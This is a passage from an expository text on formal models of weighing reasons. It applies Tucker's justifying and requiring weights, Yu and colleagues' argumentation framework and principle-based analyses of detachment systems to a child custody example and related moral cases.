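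Suppose one parent asks for shared custody. The parents' ability to cooperate favours it, with a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4 against either form of sole custody. Against shared custody, the bond has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school district has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 2.

| Option | Rival | Option's justifying weight | Rival's requiring weight | Permissible against this rival? |
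| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Father | Mother | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| Mother | Father | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Father | Shared | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Shared | Father | 1 | 3 | No |
| Mother | Shared | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Shared | Mother | 1 | 2 | No |

Shared custody loses to both forms of sole custody, so the judge may choose either parent but may not order shared custody.

This result depends on some odd weights. The bond has less justifying weight against shared custody than against custody for the mother, presumably because the child would still see the father often. Its requiring weight should then be lower too, but it stays at 3. If the requiring weights of the bond and the school district both fell to 1 against shared custody, shared custody would be permissible.

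Cooperation is also unusual because it requires more than it justifies. Tucker thinks such reasons had better be rare, since they produce dilemmas. If the requiring weight of cooperation rose from 4 to 6, neither parent's justifying weight of 5 would be enough, and shared custody, with a justifying weight of 1, would still fail. The judge would then have no permissible option, yet she has to decide the case.

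One might also ask why the bond and the school district should justify more than they require. In Tom's case, the difference comes from the burden on him, but the judge bears no such burden, and she has a legal duty to do what is best for the child. If the bond had justifying and requiring weights of 7 and the school district had weights of 6, the judge would have to give the father custody. The lower requiring weights make more sense as a way to represent the judge's discretion. An appeal court might reverse a judge only for choosing an impermissible option, while the judge still tries to find the best one.

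### From options to arguments

The model turns these results into a structure that Dung's theory can be applied to. Each option becomes an argument, and option A attacks option B if B is impermissible in the contest between them. In the custody case, each form of sole custody attacks shared custody, and there are no other attacks. The permissible options are the ones that nothing attacks.

All the weighing therefore takes place before anyone tests which arguments stand. In Prakken's model of the Dutch bill, by contrast, each round of labelling could change which reasons were compared in the next. The custody framework contains no arguments about the bond or the school, so if new evidence casts doubt on the bond, someone has to go back and change the weights.

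Taking the unattacked options can give a different result from Dung's cautious test. Suppose custody for the father beats custody for the mother, which beats shared custody, while neither custody for the father nor shared custody beats the other. Under Tucker's rule, shared custody is impermissible because it loses to custody for the mother. Dung's test reinstates shared custody because custody for the father beats the only option that attacks it. Tucker's rule seems more plausible here, since custody for the mother is still available and the judge has found it better than shared custody, even if the judge is not permitted to choose it.

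Yu and colleagues prove that the two tests agree if an option has the same reasons whatever its rival, each reason has the same weights in every contest, and all the reasons are of one type, such as reasons that justify exactly as much as they require. The invented case doesn't meet the conditions about weights and types, but the tests still agree on it because shared custody attacks nothing.

Keeping weights fixed would also save the judge work. She has to make two comparisons for each pair of options, so three options require six comparisons and ten would require 90. If the weights did not depend on which options were being compared, she would need only two totals for each option.

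### Choosing between the parents

The judge still has to choose between two permissible options. Yu and colleagues make such options attack each other, then keep an attack only if the attacker is at least as strongly permissible as its target. They measure this by subtracting the rival's requiring weight from the option's own justifying weight:

- Father: 7 − 2 = 5
- Mother: 6 − 3 = 3

Only the father's attack remains, so he gets custody.

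This step in effect brings back a single weight. Saying that 7 − 2 is greater than 6 − 3 is equivalent to saying that 7 + 3 is greater than 6 + 2, so the step adds the two weights on each side and picks the larger total, 10 against 8. It also gives an awkward result for Tom. Lunch scores 525 − 100 = 425 and the rescue scores 100 − 25 = 75, so lunch is preferred although the rescue is morally better. This happens because an option can be permissible by a wide margin without being especially good.

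The result also depends on how much cooperation justifies. If cooperation had 4 of each weight, shared custody would be permissible and would tie with awarding custody to the father, since 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1. The model would then not determine which of the two the judge should choose.

### Objections to the two weights

Matthew Bedke and Justin Snedegar raise a similar problem about the word "ought". In one sense of the word, people ought to do the best of the things they may do. Perhaps you are only required to send your mother a birthday card, but you ought to send flowers. The two weights measure how far reasons make options permissible or required, but their definitions don't determine which of two permissible options is better.

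Daniel Muñoz replies that the better option is the one with more requiring weight. This correctly ranks the rescue above standing by, since the child's life has far more requiring weight than the burns. It also favours the father, by 3 to 2. But it can give a different result from the preference step of Yu and colleagues. If the school district had a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 4, both parents would remain permissible. The father would have more total weight, by 10 to 9, but the mother would have more requiring weight, by 4 to 3.

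Tucker and several others instead add a third weight, which measures how far a reason commends an option. They then don't have to use requiring weight for something it wasn't defined to measure, but the judge has to justify another set of numbers.

Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons with more justifying than requiring weight would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Tom could refuse to suffer burns for one child on Monday, accept them for another on Tuesday and refuse again on Wednesday, even though the cases are alike. Gert and Tucker have replied to Tenenbaum. One possible answer is that the pattern may show something strange about Tom's character without making any single choice wrong, because making an optional sacrifice once does not oblige him to make it again.

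That answer would not help a judge, who needs a consistent way to choose between permissible options. If she gave custody to the father in one case and to the mother in an identical case, the second family could fairly complain. The preference step provides a consistent way to choose, even if it uses the wrong measure.

Shelly Kagan doubted that a reason could justify without requiring at all. He argued that to be a reason is to support an action, and he could not see how anyone could justifiably neglect genuine support. Tucker answers that Kagan is imagining a single scale, on which anything that pushes one option towards permissibility must push the other towards impermissibility by the same amount. With two scales, the idea of a reason that only justifies is coherent. Cases like Tom's are the main evidence that such reasons actually exist.

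### Testing different ways of weighing

Knoks and van der Torre's *Reason-Based Detachment* (2023) compares methods of weighing by the general principles they satisfy. It defines a detachment system as a relation that links a question and a set of reasons to a verdict, and tests eight such systems against 12 principles. One principle is that enough opposing reasons can overturn any verdict. Counting the reasons on each side satisfies this principle, but a system that requires the winning side to have one reason stronger than every opposing reason does not. This is why eight more aunts would not have changed the verdict against sending Max to the wedding.

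Another principle is that an option with a favourable verdict keeps it when a further reason in its favour is added. Seven of the eight systems satisfy this principle. The eighth favours an option only if every reason for it beats every reason against it, so adding a weak reason for the option can remove the favourable verdict. The heat and rain example challenges the principle, and Knoks and van der Torre remark that defenders of the principle have to say that people misdescribe the example.

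*A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024) adds weights and tests six methods. The table shows three of them, assuming each reason has the same weight in every case.

| Method | Can we remove two equal, opposed reasons without changing the verdict? | Does any new reason break a tie? | If two sets of reasons give the same verdict, does the combined set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
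| Add the weights on each side | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare the strongest reason on each side | No | No | Yes |
| Require one side to be more than twice as heavy | No | No | No |

Nadia's party illustrates the last column. If we add up the reasons, she should stay home when Omar makes only one request but go out when he makes both. If we compare only the strongest reasons, she should stay home either way. The column about ties explains the trouble with Tom and the dog. Under addition, any extra reason settles a tied choice, so the freedom to choose is easily lost. Requiring a margin makes that freedom harder to lose, but the margin is the same for everyone.

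de Wit, Knoks and van der Torre, in *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment* (2025), bring Tucker's model into this framework. Their example is a choice between saving a beloved partner and saving two strangers. One can hold that all lives are equally valuable and still permit saving the partner, if the reasons for doing so justify more than the strangers' lives require.

They find three principles that single-scale systems satisfy and dual-scale systems do not. One is Unanimity, the principle that if all the reasons favour an option, so does the verdict. In a dual-scale system, if Tom's only reason to nap is that it would be pleasant, he may nap but does not have to, because the reason has no requiring weight. Another is NoDilemmas, which the case of the man with the brick wall violates. Giving up Unanimity seems reasonable in order to explain why people may do as they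 like when nothing important is at stake. Losing NoDilemmas is more serious for courts, because a judge cannot leave a case undecided.

### Reasons that lose their weight

The model of Yu and colleagues does not yet represent disablers or attenuators. Suppose the child's bond with the father is strong because he kept the child away from the mother. A court might hold that this disables the bond as a reason or only weakens it, for example by reducing its weights from 7 and 3 to 3 and 1. If there are no other reasons for the father and no request for shared custody, the mother gets custody either way. Custody for the father is impermissible if the bond is disabled, but if the bond is only weakened, custody for him remains permissible and loses the preference step by 1 to 5.

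Whether the bond is weakened or disabled can change the outcome if another reason supports the father. Suppose the child's half-brother lives with him, and this reason has weights of 5 and 1. If the bond is weakened, the father's totals are 8 and 2 against the mother's 6 and 2, and he wins the preference step by 6 to 4. If the bond is disabled, his totals are only 5 and 1, and the mother wins by 5 to 3.

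The model can calculate both results once someone supplies the weights, but it can't derive the weights from what the father did. Tucker distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has apart from any context, from its weight in a particular case, and only the weight in the case counts in the weighing. Yu and colleagues leave formalizing the step from default weight to weight in the case to future work. Knoks and van der Torre had suggested adding facts that count neither for nor against an option but affect the reasons that do.

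The father may also deny that he kept the child away. Yu and colleagues mention that a framework could contain arguments other than options, and his denial would need to be one of them.
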